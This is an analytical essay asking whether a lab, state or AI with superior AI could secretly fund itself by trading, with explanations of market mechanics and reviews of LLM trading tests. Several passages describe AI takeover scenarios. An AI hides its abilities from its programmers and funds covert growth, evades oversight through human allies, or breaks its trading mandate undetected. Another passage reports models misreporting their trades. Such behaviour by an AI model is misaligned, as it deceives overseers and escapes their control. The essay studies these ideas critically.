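# Could an actor with superior AI earn money secretly in financial markets?

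## The claim and the basics of trading

In one scenario from the debate about how AI might concentrate power, a laboratory, a state or an AI system gets far ahead of everyone else, conceals its lead, and funds its further growth by trading in financial markets. Frontier AI development is expensive, and developers ordinarily raise the money from investors, customers or governments, who learn something about the technology in return. An actor that could earn the money by trading with strangers would avoid that scrutiny. Whether it could do so depends only partly on how good the AI is. It also depends on how markets work and on what brokers and regulators can see.

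Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes widely on AI, made the claim in a March 2026 social-media post, which gentic.news quoted in *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026). He wrote that financial markets would be the easiest place to make money fast from a superhuman AI, "almost by definition", so the first laboratory to have one would "almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". That would pay better than charging customers for access to the model, as AI companies usually do.

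In September 2024 Mollick had remarked that traders would be the first to notice such an AI. The two remarks are in tension, because a laboratory could not stay quiet for long while trading against people who would notice its AI first. Both can be true only if "noticing" covers several different things. A trader may see that somebody keeps winning without knowing who it is or why.

There is already some gap between what AI laboratories have and what the public can use. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposed that no laboratory should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. But Patel is writing about models that outsiders know exist, while the trading scenario requires a lead that no outsider suspects and income that nobody traces back to it.

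### Earlier versions of the idea

People linked machine intelligence to trading profits before today's AI companies had products. Tim Tyler's undated essay *The Awakening Marketplace* describes a "super trader scenario", in which the first machine intelligence grows out of the stock market rather than a search company or a government security agency. Tyler's model was Jim Simons, the mathematician behind the Medallion Fund, who by Tyler's figures earned an estimated $1.5 billion in 2005, $1.7 billion in 2006 and $2.8 billion in 2007 by trading with computers. Tyler reasoned that a path to superintelligence with that sort of income would be well funded. The scenario does not involve secrecy. Tyler pictured a network of human and machine traders across many countries, with the machines' share rising gradually, and thought that a secret government computer in a bunker would have trouble exploiting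 resources spread over the internet.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom added secrecy to the claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world, including economic productivity, the ability to generate wealth with which to buy influence, services and hardware. He then describes a takeover in four phases. In the third, covert preparation, the AI hides its growing abilities from its programmers and may engage in "licit or illicit economic activity" to pay for computing power and data. Bostrom does not name trading as the source of the money. He mentions financial markets as something the AI might manipulate to gain power.

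In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's page on that chapter of the book, one participant worried about an AI that trades shares and gathers trillions of dollars, enough to pay for research into still more general AI. Another replied that the world would permanently shut the stock markets before it let a single actor dominate them to that degree. This is a good argument that open dominance would fail, but it is weaker against an actor that stops well short of dominance and accepts making less money.

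The physicist Max Tegmark worked through that trade-off in fiction. The prelude to *Life 3.0* (2017), which Nautilus printed as *The Last Invention of Man*, follows the Omega team, a group inside a technology company that secretly builds a self-improving AI. They first set it to work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Every dollar they spend on rented computers brings in more than two dollars, and their money doubles every eight hours until they reach about $1 million a day, the most they can earn from these tasks without drawing attention. The story gives no such figure for trading.

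The team considers the stock market next but decides against it. New rules on derivatives limit their options, and although they expect to beat other investors easily, they expect to make far more by selling their own products. The chores had returned 9 percent an hour, which an ordinary investor would be pleased to earn in a year. They settle on a media company with AI-made films, which takes in over $100 million a day after three months. This income leads people to speculate that they have strong AI, and the team counters with a disinformation campaign. The story isn't evidence of what would happen, but it contradicts Mollick's claim, which he treated as nearly true by definition, that a superhuman AI would make money fastest in markets.

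In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumes AI systems that are about as capable as people, not superhuman. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Each copy might have the skills of a highly paid professional, such as a quantitative trader. Karnofsky concedes that it is hard to say how fast these copies could make money in markets. One reason for doubt is that a million equally skilled traders looking at the same prices will find many of the same opportunities, and the first to act on an opportunity uses it up for the others.

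### How a trade makes money

Someone who buys 100 shares at $50 and sells them at $53 makes $300 before costs. But the price already reflects what other people expect. If everybody knew on Monday that the shares would sell for $53 on Friday, nobody would sell at $50 on Monday. To profit without relying on luck, a trader must therefore be informed, meaning that they know something about future prices that the current price does not reflect. Somebody must also be willing to sell to them, such as a pension fund that has no opinion about the shares but needs cash to pay its pensioners. Economists call the fund's kind of trading noise trading.

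Trading costs reduce the $300. A dealer might offer to buy the shares at $49.98 and to sell them at $50.02, so anyone who buys and immediately sells loses four cents a share. Large orders cost more per share because they use up the shares on offer at the best price. An order for 100 shares goes through at $50.02, while an order for a million might drive the price up to $51 before the buyer has them all. This price movement against the trader is called market impact. A market has high liquidity when people can trade a lot in it without moving the price much.

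An edge is an advantage that makes expected profit positive after all these costs, and it can be tiny. A trader who wins or loses $100 on each bet, pays $3 in costs, and is right 52 percent of the time makes an average of $52 minus $48 minus $3, or $1 a bet. At 51 percent, the same trader loses an average of $1 a bet. Over a year of 10,000 unrelated bets, the 52-percent trader's expected profit is $10,000, but the result typically differs from that by about $10,000 in either direction, and roughly one year in six ends in a loss. With a million such bets a year, the expected profit is $1 million and the typical deviation is only about $100,000, so losing years almost never happen.

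Traders measure this steadiness with the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. Ignoring interest, it is about 1 in the first case and about 10 in the second. An AI that found many small, unrelated opportunities could become rich without ever making a spectacular bet. But hardly any human trader has such a steady record, so it could give the AI away if anyone saw it.

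A trader who expects a price to fall can also profit, by short selling. For example, the trader borrows 100 shares, sells them at $50, buys them back at $40 and returns them. The gain is $1,000, less a fee to the lender. If the price rises to $70 instead, the loss is $2,000, and the potential loss is unlimited because a price can rise without limit.

Borrowing money enlarges both gains and losses. A trader who has $1 million and borrows $4 million from a broker can hold $5 million of shares. A rise of 2 percent earns $100,000, which is 10 percent of the trader's own money. A fall of 20 percent loses the whole $1 million, and the broker will usually demand more cash or sell the shares well before that. A trader can therefore be right about where a price will end up and still go bankrupt before it gets there. Current AI models do not reliably account for this risk. Elm Wealth (2026), an investment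 firm, had several of them play a trading game in the role of a wealthy, middle-aged investor. Claude and ChatGPT made money, but the firm judged that the models had taken far too much risk for such a person.

Three kinds of contract give a trader exposure to a price without ownership of the asset:

- A **future** is an agreement to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. A trader who agrees to buy 1,000 barrels of oil at $70 might put down a deposit of $7,000 on a position of $70,000. If the price goes to $73, the trader gains $3,000.
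- An **option** is a right to buy or sell at a fixed price, without the duty to do so. Suppose a share costs $50, and a trader pays $2 for the right to buy it at $55 within three months. If the share rises to $65, the right is worth $10 and the profit is $8. If it never passes $55, the trader loses the $2 and nothing else. *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, an online discussion of investing ahead of advanced AI, recommends options for this reason: they give a lot of exposure for little money down, and a loss cannot reach the buyer's other assets.
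- A **swap**, in the form that matters here, is a contract by which a bank pays a client the gains on an asset that the client does not itself own. On a swap over $10 million of shares, a rise of 5 percent brings the client $500,000, less the bank's charge. After a fall of 5 percent the client pays the bank $500,000 plus the charge.

All three let a trader take a large position with a small starting sum, but they do not create more mispriced assets to trade. Every strategy has a capacity, an amount of money beyond which it earns no additional profit, because by then the trader's own orders have corrected the mispricing.

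A hedge fund invests outside clients' money for a fee. If it manages $1 billion and charges a traditional fee of 2 percent of the assets and 20 percent of the profit, a gain of 10 percent in a year earns the manager about $40 million. A proprietary trading firm trades its owners' money, so it keeps the whole $100 million from the same gain, and it has no clients who expect reports. A market maker continuously offers to buy and sell, like the dealer with the prices of $49.98 and $50.02. If it buys a million shares and sells a million at those prices, it earns $40,000. It loses when the customer is better informed, for instance when it sells at $50.02 to somebody with good reason to expect $53. Market makers therefore have a strong interest in working out which customers know more than they do. In practice, one company may do two or all three of these jobs.

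### Three levels of detection

A hidden actor can lose its secrecy at three levels: someone notices the unusual profit, someone identifies who earns it, or someone infers that superior AI is the cause.

Suppose a laboratory trades wheat futures through a broker. A market maker finds that it loses money whenever one particular stream of orders arrives, and starts quoting more cautiously. It has reached the first level without knowing who is trading. The broker has had the laboratory's name on file since the account opened but has never looked closely at the profits, so it has reached the second level without the first. A journalist who puts the two together still has to work out whether the profits come from superior AI, luck, unusual data, a gifted human team, or inside information (non-public, price-moving information that certain people are legally forbidden to trade on). The levels can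 also be reached in a different order, if an employee reveals the AI before anyone has looked at a single trade.

Simons's earnings, for example, were publicly attributed to him, but his firm kept the methods behind them secret. On this reading, Mollick's two remarks are compatible, because traders may well be the first to notice a profit they cannot explain, and the laboratory may still keep its AI secret.

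*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier 2026), a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, gives a reason why the third level might be especially hard to reach. It considers AI traders that can predict people well but whose decisions people cannot interpret. The economist Markus Brunnermeier illustrates this with the board game Go. In March 2016, professional commentators at first took the program AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol for a mistake, and understood its value only later. The parallel with hidden trading is loose, because everybody watching knew that a machine had made the move.

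Brunnermeier also expects that an AI that breaks its trading mandate would escape detection more easily than human rogue traders have, because nobody can explain its decisions. He presents this as an extreme scenario for which regulators should prepare. Even if he is right, a broker can still see the AI's trades. Its opacity may hide why it made a profit, but does much less to hide the profit or who owns it.

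### Who the hidden actor might be

A state needs trading profits least. It can tax and borrow, and it can fund a secret project from a secret budget. It can also keep a technical lead for years. Bostrom recalls that cryptographers at Britain's communications security group knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. But trading on an idea secretly is harder than keeping it unpublished, because every trade has another party. Trading would help a state mainly if it wanted money its own legislature did not know about, or foreign currency to spend abroad.

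An AI laboratory needs the money most, and needs it quickly because its rivals are spending too. Its staff, shareholders or auditors may also reveal the secret. The second level of detection brings the third very close, because everyone knows that the laboratory builds AI and would almost certainly suspect that AI had earned an unexplained fortune.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, discusses the possibility that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. A dozen people can keep a secret better than a company can, but they start with little capital, and a bank may well ask where their sudden wealth came from.

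An AI system acting on its own would have to hide from its developers as well as the market. Bostrom points out that its parts would be perfectly loyal, so a competitor would have no disgruntled employees to bribe. But the AI has no legal identity with which to open an account. Karnofsky suggests it could recruit human allies, who would officially own the property, so the authorities would have little reason to look. This solves the legal problem, but the AI would lose some of the loyalty advantage Bostrom describes, because human allies could change sides.

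These actors need different amounts of money and fear different observers, but for each of them the claim holds only if the same five premises are all true. The larger the sums in the second premise, the harder it is to satisfy the third and fourth.

1. Superior AI gives its owner a trading edge.
2. The edge yields sums large enough to matter strategically.
3. Other traders do not notice.
4. Brokers and regulators do not find out who is behind the trades.
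5. The hidden actor can turn the money into further AI capability.

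## Would superior AI predict prices better?

Anyone who predicts prices from public data competes with others who have the same data and whose expectations are already reflected in the price. The efficient market hypothesis is the stronger claim that, as Knowledge at Wharton puts it, prices immediately incorporate all available information. Economists distinguish three versions, in which prices reflect only past prices, all public information, or private information as well. If the second version, which matters most here, were exactly true, an AI that read every company report better than any analyst would earn no more, for the same risk, than someone who bought the whole market, because prices would already reflect whatever the AI worked out.

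### Why some profit must remain

Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can't fully reflect all available information if information costs anything. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to count the cars outside a retailer's shops, and the count helps to predict sales. If the share price already reflected the count, nobody would pay for it. But then nobody would trade on it, so the price could not reflect it.

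In their model, the return on a share has two parts. Traders can pay a fixed cost to learn the first part, but nobody can learn the second. Traders who pay will buy when the first part is high, which pushes up the price. Others can then infer some of the information from the price for free, but not all of it, because noise trading also moves the price. As more traders pay, the price reveals more of the information and paying becomes less worthwhile. The number of informed traders stops growing when the extra profit from being informed just covers the cost.

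A superior AI could profit in this world by gathering information more cheaply. If it can count the cars from satellite images for $10,000, it keeps most of the $1 million that its rivals have to spend, until they find the cheaper method. It could also learn to predict something that nobody could before, and the price would not reflect that knowledge until the AI began to trade.

The theory does not give the size of either profit. Nobody can predict some price changes, because they depend on things that are not yet settled. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $60 if it wins a patent case and $40 if it loses. Traders think the chances are even, so the price is $50. An AI that has studied the judge's earlier rulings correctly puts the chance of winning at 60 percent, which makes the shares worth $52 on average. If it buys at $50, it will gain $2 a share on average, but it will still lose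 $10 a share four times out of ten. If the judge is undecided, greater intelligence will not improve the forecast. This is the main weakness in Mollick's view that a superhuman AI would make money in markets "almost by definition". Greater intelligence helps only with the part of the future that present information determines, and nobody knows how large that part is.

### Many small bets

In 1989 the financial economist Richard Grinold gave a formula for how a small edge becomes a steady income over many bets, the fundamental law of active management:

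information ratio = skill per bet × √(number of independent bets per year)

The information ratio is the average return above a benchmark, divided by the volatility of that extra return. For a trader with no exposure to the general market, it equals the Sharpe ratio. Skill per bet is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect foresight. When every bet wins or loses the same amount, this correlation equals the share of bets won minus the share lost.

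A trader who is right 50.75 percent of the time therefore has a skill of 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015. This looks worthless, since such forecasts explain only about 0.02 percent of the variation in outcomes. But with enough bets the income becomes very steady:

| Independent bets per year | Information ratio at a skill of 0.015 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 |

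The law leaves out trading costs. This trader wins 50.75 percent of bets and so gains an average of $1.50 on a $100 bet. The $3 of costs in the earlier example would turn that profit into a loss.

It matters just as much that the bets are independent. Suppose the 100,000 bets come in groups of 100 that win and lose together, for instance because the trader buys 100 bank shares on a single view about interest rates. The trader then has in effect only 1,000 bets, and the ratio falls from 4.7 to 0.47. Even if the results of any two of the 100,000 bets have a correlation of just 0.001, the ratio is again about 0.47, and adding more bets at that correlation cannot raise it noticeably. Running more copies of the same AI therefore adds little by itself, because copies that share a mistaken belief about the economy will lose money on the same day. A superior AI would have to find different reasons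 to trade, or be right more often for the reasons it has. Doubling its skill would raise the ratio as much as quadrupling the number of independent bets.

The ratio also determines how long it takes to tell skill from luck. By the usual statistical standard, a trader with a ratio of 1 needs about four years of results, while one with a ratio of 4.7 needs a little over two months.

### Language models as traders

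Alpha Arena, a contest in which the start-up Nof1 gives language models real money to trade, is the best-known public test, but it falls far short of that standard. In Season 1, which began on 18 October 2025, six models traded $10,000 each for 17 days. They traded cryptocurrency perpetual futures, which have no end date, and could take positions of up to 20 times their money. All received the same instructions and price data but no news. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 gained 5 percent. The other four lost heavily. Accounts of the losses differ. For GPT-5, Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* gives 63 percent, while the final balance in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* implies 59 percent.

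Over 17 days, only a trader with an information ratio above 9 could be clearly distinguished from a lucky one. Qwen3-Max won with 43 trades, often using a lot of borrowed money, and Season 1 included no comparison with simply holding bitcoin. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 promised more statistical rigour and controls in later rounds.

Season 1.5 followed, running for about two weeks in November and December 2025. Eight models each traded tokens that track US technology shares under four sets of rules, with $10,000 for each set. They lost about a third of the total $320,000, and only six of the 32 accounts made a profit. xAI's Grok 4.20 gained 35 percent under the rules that let it see its rivals' results, but only 12 percent across all four sets. With 32 accounts, one could easily gain 35 percent by chance. Season 2, with longer trading and more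 controls, had not started by late November 2026.

Other contests came out much the same. The blogger Jim Moran compared 11 arenas, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports, and found at least one profitable model in every one of them, but a profitable median model in only two. Several tests from 2026 cover other markets or use more accounts:

- *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts that users funded with real cryptocurrency. In each of them a Qwen3 agent traded small, speculative tokens for 21 days. The agents showed no ability to predict price direction. A later group, which traded mostly with simulated money from June to August 2026, lost money and did worse than a matched group of retail traders. The large number of accounts reduces luck in individual choices, but they all traded in the same market at the same time.
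- In *LiveOption* (2026), language models traded options, and their typical returns were negative in every task. The researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made, and after that only the largest difference, in trading around company earnings, still counted as more than luck.
- HKU, the University of Hong Kong, ran six weeks of live trading. Kimi K2.5 made the highest return, and GPT-5.4 risked little and so gained and lost little. The university calls the result a snapshot.
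- For *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), agents traded US shares every hour with simulated money, starting in November 2025. Models that could explain financial concepts well often failed to trade profitably on them. Trading live prevents a model from remembering the answers, but it does not remove luck or the effect of a rising market.
- The start-up General Reasoning gave eight AI systems detailed statistics and had them bet on a re-creation of the 2023–24 Premier League football season. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money. Betting odds, like prices, already contain other people's forecasts, so knowing which team is better is not enough.

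*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) went furthest in separating skill from luck and general market gains. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the return that remains after subtracting the returns from the market and common investment styles. Wang ran six small and mid-size models 91 times through three periods of the US market: the rise of January to November 2026, the fall of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. The models made decisions once a week and held shares in at most ten of 56 large companies.

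Because this was a simulation on past data, Wang had to exclude information that would not have been available at the time. When the test matched news to prices by calendar date, a simple rule that buys after good headlines and sells short after bad ones appeared to earn 0.32 percent per trade, because it traded at closing prices on news from later the same evening. With correct times, the rule lost 0.07 percent per trade. Models can also recall past price moves from training. Without any data provided, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how shares had moved in 2022, and its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. Wang therefore also ran each period with the companies and dates disguised, and marked which results came from before a model's training cutoff.

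None of the 91 runs produced a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3 percent a year. In disguised runs of the 2026 period, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6 to 8.1 percent, while an S&P 500 index fund returned 12.1 percent. Wang also replaced each chosen share with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and the random shares did about as well. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so most rankings based on a single run are unreliable.

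The models' use of news shows that they had little skill per bet. The five that traded actively all preferred shares with favourable news, but the correlation between Wang's news score and the following week's return was 0.004, indistinguishable from zero. Even if that correlation were real and every share in every week were an independent bet, the information ratio would be only about 0.2. Wang also ran two of the models without headlines, and they earned about as much as they had with headlines.

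But the test could not reliably detect a small edge. The models made 9,101 purchases and sales, and half of them came out ahead. Over that many trades, a trader who is right 50.75 percent of the time would average about 68 more successes than a guesser, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 48. Wang's results are good evidence against a large edge in these models, but they don't rule out a small one that could make a fortune over 100,000 bets.

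A profitable run may also be weak evidence that a model reasoned well. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 models through 3,198 live decisions about Chinese shares. In 73 percent of the cases where a model traded, there was at least one mismatch between the trade and the model's report of it, the available evidence or the state of the account. The most common problem was missing evidence. When the researchers replayed the record without the flagged trades, the portfolios' results changed noticeably.

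### Funds and specialist systems

All these contests test a language model as a lone trader. Professional firms use AI differently and get better results. Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge-fund companies, runs a fund in which machine learning makes most of the decisions. Greg Jensen, who leads the effort, invested in OpenAI's first funding round and later became one of Anthropic's first investors (Fortune, 2024). The fund has raised more than $5 billion since it opened in 2024, and it gained 11 percent in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Bridgewater's main human-led fund gained 34 percent that year, and its All Weather fund gained 20.4 percent (Hedgeweek).

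Raw returns are a poor comparison because the funds take different amounts of risk. According to GMT8 Press, Bridgewater's chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, says the AI fund's returns are unrelated to those of the firm's human traders. If so, the fund could be valuable even with a lower return, because it adds independent bets. But one annual return, without a volatility or a benchmark, is not enough to tell skill from luck or market gains.

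Bridgewater's researchers have published a more informative test of their forecasting system. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25. On a standard set of questions about world events, the system did about as well as expert human forecasters. On questions from busy prediction markets, where people bet on events, it was less accurate than the market price, scoring 0.126 against the market's 0.111.

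However, an average of the system's forecast and the market's was more accurate than either alone. A forecaster can therefore be less accurate than the price and still have information that the price leaves out. An AI could make money without being better than the market at everything, but it would have to recognise cases in which the market is wrong by more than the trading costs.

The hedge fund Balyasny compared AI with market odds on company mergers. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, a buyer offers $60 a share, and the price rises to $58. If the price would fall back to $50 without the deal, traders are giving the deal about an 80 percent chance. Balyasny's system reads long deal documents and estimates the chances that a deal will close on the announced terms, attract a higher bid or collapse. Its developers trained it on reasoning about past deals and tested it on more than 400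 unseen large deals from 42 countries. On a version of the Brier score that gives rare outcomes as much weight as common ones, it scored 0.151, which was 24 percent better than the market's odds.

This is the strongest published evidence that an AI can find mispricing in public data. The system and the market forecast the same deals, so a rising market can't explain the result, and luck is a less likely explanation over several hundred deals than in a two-week contest. But Balyasny measured accuracy, not profit, and few large mergers happen each year. Even a skill of 0.1 per deal, nearly seven times that of the trader who is right 50.75 percent of the time, gives an information ratio of only 1 with 100 independent deals a year. The gain came from specialised training and expert guidance; general-purpose frontier models, including the most capable ones in the comparison, did no better than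 the market's odds.

EquiLibre, a Prague company of about 25 people, reports the most impressive trading record. Its three founders worked at Google DeepMind, and before that they built DeepStack, a program that beat professional poker players. Their agents use reinforcement learning, so they improve through trial, error and reward rather than depending on a language model's general knowledge. Bloomberg's *Ex-DeepMind Trio Bring Algos, AI Poker Prowess to Tower Research* (2024) reports that EquiLibre agreed in late 2023 to work exclusively with the trading firm Tower Research Capital. According to a mid-2026 summary by Lara Translate, *The DeepMind trio who built a poker AI are now making money*, chief executive Martin Schmid says the agents have not had a losing month since 2025.

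If that means 18 months, a trader who was only guessing would match it about once in 260,000 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. Rising markets don't explain it well either, since US shares had losing months in that period. But the claim comes from the company, which had been raising money, and nobody has published the returns behind it. Some strategies also win a little every month until they suddenly lose a lot. If the record is as good as it sounds, it shows that a small team with AI can have a steady edge, but we can't tell from it how much of that edge comes from the AI and how much from Tower's fast connections and low trading costs.

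### What sceptics say, and the case of an unreleased system

Vasant Dhar, a New York University professor who has traded with machine learning since the 1990s, doubts that AI will master markets as it has mastered other tasks. Prices are mostly noise, and the little signal they contain changes. Unlike the features that identify a cat in a photograph, a pattern in prices tends to disappear once enough people trade on it.

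The shortage of data makes this worse. To tell a skill of 0.015 from luck, a researcher needs about 18,000 independent observations. For daily forecasts of a single share, that takes 70 years of prices, and the economy of 70 years ago is a poor guide to today's. Programs learned Go by playing millions of games against themselves, but even a more intelligent system can't rerun the stock market to create more history. It could make better use of the existing data by combining thousands of shares or by understanding why a pattern should hold. Trading within the day produces far more data, which may be one reason firms with automated agents concentrate on it.

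Sceptics add that rivals will have the same models. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied this with the minority game, in which every player picks one of two sides at the same moment and those on the less crowded side win. Markets work a little like this, because a trade stops paying when everybody makes it. Suppose weaker players favour a predictable side with probability ½ + ε, and stronger players recognise this and choose the other side with probability q. If the stronger players all act alike, their advantage vanishes when their share of the population reaches

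f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

That is 25 percent with ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, but only 17 percent with a perfectly reliable model (q = 1), because better players crowd onto the right side more consistently. Chong and colleagues then had 11 language-model agents play the game. A single agent using the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a small and noisy advantage over ten that used a weaker one. When two or three of the 11 agents used the stronger model, they had no advantage, and when six did, they did worse than the other five. This was a small pilot with one pair of models, and a real market is far more complicated.

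Competition from rivals explains why a model that everyone can rent should not be expected to beat the market for long. But a hidden actor has a model that nobody else can use, so it is in a position similar to that of the single stronger player. The poor results of public models are therefore weaker evidence against the claim than they first appear.

Public evidence may also miss successes. The data scientist Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly of the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge, partly because the models' training data lacks the practical methods of secretive trading firms. He expects that once AI trading strategies do work, "you will not hear about it for a while" (quoted in ThinkAdvisor). This is plausible, but we would also expect to hear of no successes if no strategy worked.

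Whether stronger models trade better is still unclear. Doug Clinton, whose firm tests how well models predict company earnings, says they tend to improve with each release, and ChatGPT got the direction right 68 percent of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Predicting prices is harder than predicting earnings, because other traders may expect the same earnings. In Wang's tests, the newest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gained 2.4 percent in the 2026 period and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 8.1 percent, but one run of each is too few to rank them. None of the six models Wang tested was unreleased or among the largest on sale in late 2026.

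A laboratory with a much stronger system would also be unlikely to use it as these contests do. It could have the AI collect data, test thousands of possible patterns and write a separate trading program for each one that survives. Even the weaker models in Wang's study could have carried out such a plan, but they lacked an idea worth carrying out. When instructed to hold more cash in uncertain markets, GPT-5.6 Luna cut the share of its money in stocks by 30 percentage points on average, with a reduction in all six comparisons.

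A system far better at this research would probably find some edge in public data, because Grossman and Stiglitz's argument allows for one and specialised systems already seem to have found some. It is much less certain that the edge would be large, or that it would grow in proportion to the AI's intelligence. The laboratory could test the system on live prices with simulated money. If the information ratio were close to 4.7, the laboratory would know within a few months that the system had an edge, before placing any order that others could see.

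## Trading on one's own secrets

A hidden actor also has an edge from private information, because it knows what it has built and what it will do next. For example, a laboratory about to release a program to replace a listed company's main product can bet against that company's shares, even if its AI predicts prices no better than anyone else's.

### The inventor's bet

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, argued that inventors can earn money from the price changes their inventions cause, as well as from the inventions themselves. His example is Eli Whitney, who in 1794 patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds. Whitney and his partners spent years suing people who copied it, mostly without success. But they could have made money in another way:

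1. Whitney knew before anyone else that cleaning cotton was about to become cheap, so planters would grow much more of it.
2. He could work out which prices this would change. Cotton land, warehouses and sites along the shipping routes would gain value. Raw cotton would probably get cheaper, and wool producers would face stronger competition.
3. While the machine was still secret, he could buy the land and agree to sell cotton later at the current price.
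4. He could then publicise the machine, wait for prices to change and take his profit.

This income does not depend on a patent. Copying ruined Whitney's legal strategy, but it would have helped a bet on prices, because prices change faster when more people use the machine. As far as Hirshleifer could tell, Whitney never made such a bet.

Hirshleifer shows the size of the possible gain in a small model. Everyone has 100 units of corn today. Next year each person will get 200 units if the harvest is good and 80 if it is poor. People can trade claims that pay one unit of corn next year, but only after a good harvest, or only after a poor one. Under his assumptions, a good-harvest claim costs 0.3 units of today's corn and a poor-harvest claim costs 0.5. Each person's wealth is therefore

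100 + (200 × 0.3) + (80 × 0.5) = 200

Suppose one trader learns that the harvest will be good. The trader exchanges everything for good-harvest claims, getting 200 ÷ 0.3, or about 667, and then tells everybody. The price of these claims rises to 0.5, so the trader's wealth rises from 200 to 333. There is no more corn than before, so the whole gain comes at other people's expense.

Hirshleifer concludes that speculators have a strong incentive to publicise what they know once they have placed their bets. Publicising news about a harvest only makes prices adjust sooner, since everyone will eventually see the harvest. He calls such knowledge foreknowledge and distinguishes it from discovery, which stays hidden until somebody reveals it. A secret AI is a discovery, so if its owner hides both the AI and everything it does, prices will not respond to it and a bet on its effects will earn nothing.

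Hirshleifer also names several limits. An inventor may have little money to bet with. Selling the information to richer speculators is difficult, because anyone could claim to have a valuable secret. An invention's importance also doesn't determine how much it moves prices. A small improvement in locomotives, for example, might change the route of a new railway and transform land values there. And Whitney could not be sure that cotton would get cheaper, because many other things affect its price. Hirshleifer therefore left open whether speculation would reward inventors enough to replace patents.

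### When AI news moved prices

The bet works only if the inventor can foresee the effect on prices, the effect is large, and it comes while the inventor can still afford to hold the position. Recent AI news has moved prices a great deal, but even the laboratories involved would have found it hard to foresee the direction and timing.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 rivalled leading American models, and DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model it was built on cost less than $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, as investors feared that AI developers would need fewer of its chips. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in stock-market history. Someone who had shorted $1 billion of the shares at the previous close would have made about $170 million in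 a day, before costs.

But the fall came a week after the release, and Nvidia's shares rose by about 4 percent in between. A trader who bought an ordinary option to sell them, expiring at the end of that week, would have lost everything they paid for it. The shares regained about 9 percent the day after the fall, and by late October 2025 they cost more than $200, up from about $143 before the fall. One possible reason is that cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it, which raises demand for chips. DeepSeek knew how cheaply it had trained its model, but it could not tell from this whether to bet for or against Nvidia.

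The hedge fund High-Flyer, DeepSeek's sister company, paid for DeepSeek's research. The investor Bill Ackman publicly asked whether High-Flyer had made a fortune betting against Nvidia, but he gave no evidence. Investors had a week to study DeepSeek's R1 model before Nvidia's shares fell, so High-Flyer could not have known from the release alone which day to bet on.

A developer may also fail to predict how investors will react to its products. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapt its office agent, Claude Cowork, to particular kinds of work, including legal work. On 3 February, investors sold shares in software and data companies. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, lost about 16 percent that day, and the affected companies together lost roughly $285 billion in market value. The plug-ins consisted largely of instructions and connections to other software,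 for a model that customers could already use. Anthropic knew exactly what the plug-ins did, but not that investors would react much more strongly than they had to many earlier AI products.

A laboratory could bet against a rival's shares before every release and accept that most of these bets will fail. If one release in 20 makes the shares fall by 16 percent and the others have no effect, the average gain is 0.8 percent per release, before costs. That is a good return for a few days, but far less than the 16 percent falls that make headlines.

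Bitcoin fell during the week in December 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Bitcoin owners depend on cryptography to stop others from spending their coins. But most of the fall came before the announcement, so it was a less ideal opportunity for this kind of trade than it first appears.

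On Wednesday 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that breaks codes and protects government networks, called for a faster transition to cryptography that can resist quantum computers. The next morning the head of Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, published a memo declaring a "Code Red" to speed up the company's work on this transition (Roberts, 2026, *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red*). Rumours added to the alarm. One, which OpenAI staff denied, was that OpenAI had enabled ordinary computers to solve the relevant mathematics as efficiently as quantum computers. 凤凰网科技's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), which summarises CoinDesk's reporting, gives a low of about $41,400 and a loss of about 25 percent over the week.

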